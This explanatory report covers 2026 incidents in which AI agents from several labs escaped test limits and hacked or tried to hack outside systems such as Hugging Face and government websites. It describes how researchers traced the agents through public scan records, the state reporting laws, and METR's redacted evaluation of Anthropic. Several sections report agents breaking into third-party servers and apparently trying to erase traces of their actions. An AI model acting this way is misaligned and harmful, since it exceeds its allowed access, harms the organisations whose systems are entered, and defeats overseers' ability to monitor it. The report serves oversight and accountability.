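OpenAI began its review after a more conspicuous failure. In July, several of its agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Chi Onwurah, a British MP, recounts in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). OpenAI reported the incident on 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore.

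Other companies then disclosed failures in their own tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic announced four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

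Outside researchers found some of the attempts by OpenAI's agents. Transluce, a nonprofit AI oversight lab, told the US Department of Education about one of them.

| System | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI reviewed old runs and told the agency after 83 days |
| US Department of Education website (a failed attempt) | 17 June | Transluce found it in a public archive and told the department after 100 days |
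| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | OpenAI reported it eight days after the activity ended |
| Outside systems in four Anthropic cases | During cybersecurity tests | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September |
| Another company, in Meta's case | During testing | Meta confirmed it, and CNN reported it in August |
| Three companies, in Google's case | During testing | Google confirmed it, and The Indian Express reported it in September |

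The number of incidents in this table is not a fair basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI searched billions of old runs, and a company that searched fewer would probably find fewer incidents. Similarly, Police Scotland had no false matches to report because it kept no count of them.

Outside testers can cause incidents as well as find them. METR (2026), a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, searched its own tests in August for evidence of agents hacking third parties and found none.

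### What public records of web traffic revealed

Transluce found its evidence without any access to OpenAI. It began by searching urlquery.net, a security service for checking suspicious web addresses that publishes records of many of its scans. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. The agents seemed to be using the service to reach websites that they couldn't open directly.

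The evidence is fairly strong from 6 March 2026 onwards and weaker for some activity in November 2025. In May and June, the agents tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of these attempts seems to have worked. The agents had apparently been looking for ordinary statistics and turned to hacking when other methods failed.

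It was harder to work out whose agents they were. Other researchers had noticed one group of agents on an obscure wiki, and OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. Cable and colleagues linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to that group because the targets, methods and timing matched. They didn't make the same direct link for the university.

The Department of Education's case came from a different source, a Portuguese web archive called Arquivo.pt. According to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), agents used the archive to send the department's website more than 200,000 requests on 17 June. More than 10,000 of these carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone can add a tag to a web address, so those letters don't prove that OpenAI was responsible. But 99.6% of the tagged requests fitted a single question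 about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states, which came from a published test of AI search skills. People browsing the site for their own reasons would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

Canada's national archive received 899 requests that resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, including 13 that contained hacking attempts. The researchers were more cautious about these requests and did not confidently attribute them to the company.

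Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates computer break-ins, began its own search in late September and within days traced agent activity to 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that most of the data was public. The activity continued until 20 September, more than a month after OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach.

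These discoveries raise the question of whether OpenAI could have noticed sooner. Сизов (2026) points out in *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, that Transluce needed only weeks and public records. However, Transluce began after others had found the wiki, so it knew what to look for. OpenAI says it has contacted dozens of affected organisations, including governments and universities.

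### Website owners as witnesses

The organisations whose systems the agents reached are the nearest equivalent to people whom police arrested after a false match. Both have evidence of their own, and neither agreed to take part. In some ways the organisations are better placed, because a server's log records the time of each request to the second and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. They also usually have technical staff, and they don't have to gather evidence from jail.

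But a man under arrest knows that something has happened to him, whereas Services Australia apparently didn't know for 12 weeks that the agent had been inside its server. The Department of Education said only that it had seen no impact on its services. Busy websites receive automated traffic all the time, and a failed attempt may look like thousands of others.

An owner who does notice may blame the wrong party. The requests to the Department of Education passed through an archive in Portugal, so the department's logs would probably have pointed there. Even if a log led to an AI company, it wouldn't show what the company had asked the agent to do or whether staff were watching. Only the company has those records, just as only the police had the list of candidates in Francisco Arteaga's case.

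Website owners can therefore help more once somebody gives them a date to check. Cable and colleagues published their data, so any organisation can search it for its own address and compare the entries with its logs. It has to do this soon, because many organisations delete logs after a few months. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes another organisation that could make this comparison.

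Public records laws don't cover OpenAI, but they do cover many of the places its agents went. The University of New Mexico is a public university, so a journalist could ask it for security reports about its digital library on 25 and 26 May. The university might withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but the Australian documents, which include the times of OpenAI's email and the agency's response, show how much can still come out. Hugging Face is a private company, so these laws don't cover it.

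Even if every owner checked, the total would be a minimum, because the researchers could see only what agents did through services that publish their records. They warn that successful attempts may have gone through private scans or other routes. Asymmetric Security also found signs that agents had tried to erase traces of their actions.

### What three state laws require

Onwurah asked the British government in September which reporting rules covered incidents like the Hugging Face hack and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the United States, three states have passed laws covering developers of the most advanced models.

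California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, so Transluce or an affected university could too. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, where outsiders are least able to see failures.

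Outside groups can't use public records requests to get incident reports, summaries of internal risk or reports by employees, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but with the information anonymised and combined. An outside group might learn that there had been six incidents but not which companies were involved.

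The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers stolen or altered model files and loss of control of a model, but only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The Medicare breach probably fits none of these descriptions. If the law had covered it, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California officials, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered.

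New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. On the Medicare timeline, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. New York's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, so a company will probably object if a reporter requests its incident report.

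A shorter deadline would lead to more mistakes in early reports. It also wouldn't have reduced the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A reporting law can deal with companies that keep quiet about known failures, but it does little about failures they haven't found.

Audits may help more with undiscovered failures. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because the law requires these audits, a company can't cancel the next one if it dislikes the last one's findings. How much outsiders gain will depend on what auditors check and how much they publish. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy could miss a break-in that the policy didn't anticipate.

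Employees are the other possible source. SB 53 bans large developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its response. These protections don't cover contractors or most engineers. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. New York's general law covers reports to public bodies of a substantial danger to public health or safety.

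SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper. An engineer who had found the Medicare breach in July and thought the company was moving too slowly would have taken a legal risk by calling a reporter. The engineer might not have been protected for telling the attorney general either, unless the breach broke a law or posed a danger serious enough to qualify.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

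Outside groups can also ask a company for access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop new models faster than anyone can check them. Outsiders can't answer the question by testing a public chatbot, because much of the evidence concerns models that the company hasn't released.

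METR put about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic showed METR training measurements, computing budgets, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's description in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

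Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

The part of the argument that readers can follow rests on a score that combines many tests. METR fitted one trend to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to those after it. The second trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The evidence is therefore stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling.

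METR also had informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the result.

The inside access was most clearly useful when METR compared the public and private versions of the same document. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but readers couldn't tell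 from it how close that guess was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a possibility that no test of a released model could have revealed.

### Weighing a conclusion without its evidence

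Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, whereas the University of Essex researchers who studied the Metropolitan Police's trials offered the force only a draft and a right of reply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had cut.

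That reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the details could speed up the whole industry, which is the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular cut served. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in October 2025, it judged the redactions to be justified on balance (METR, 2025). Brinsa notes that this time METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

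The redactions also make the reasons for expecting progress to continue much harder for the public to check than the estimate of recent progress. Readers can see the test scores and argue about the trend, but Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop research from speeding up further.

Readers who can't examine the evidence have to judge the evaluator, and that judgment can matter as much as anything in the published report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If METR would report this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, its report should raise the reader's estimate to 63% (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)). If METR would report it half the time even when it was false, the estimate should rise only to 41%.

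METR's record gives some grounds for trust. In May 2026, METR said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published those criticisms or the review in November.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify evaluators this close to the people they were checking. He also says METR is too small and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Friendship wouldn't necessarily lead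 METR to underestimate AI progress, since many people in both organisations worry about fast progress and might be too ready to see it. The objection about Anthropic's control over access is harder to answer, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid displeasing the company, even if nobody mentions it.

Anthropic's agreement with the findings adds little evidence that they are correct. A company's admission can be good evidence because companies usually play down bad news. But rapid progress is also a selling point, so a company may not mind a finding that it is moving twice as fast.

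In mid-October, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. This access should make it easier for METR to notice problems, but it doesn't let anyone else check METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make claims about risk that are precise enough for an auditor to confirm or reject, so evaluators have to use discretion, and outsiders need to see the evidence to know whether they used it well.

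One option is to show the evidence to someone else in confidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused a week later. White, its head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

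The argument about helping competitors is much weaker against this second request, since the committee wouldn't publish the material. Anthropic could still worry about leaks. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have little power to punish a company that refuses, especially one based abroad. The US Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. If either body got the report, it would need technical advisers who had no part in METR's work and no ties to Anthropic or its rivals, and few people qualify.
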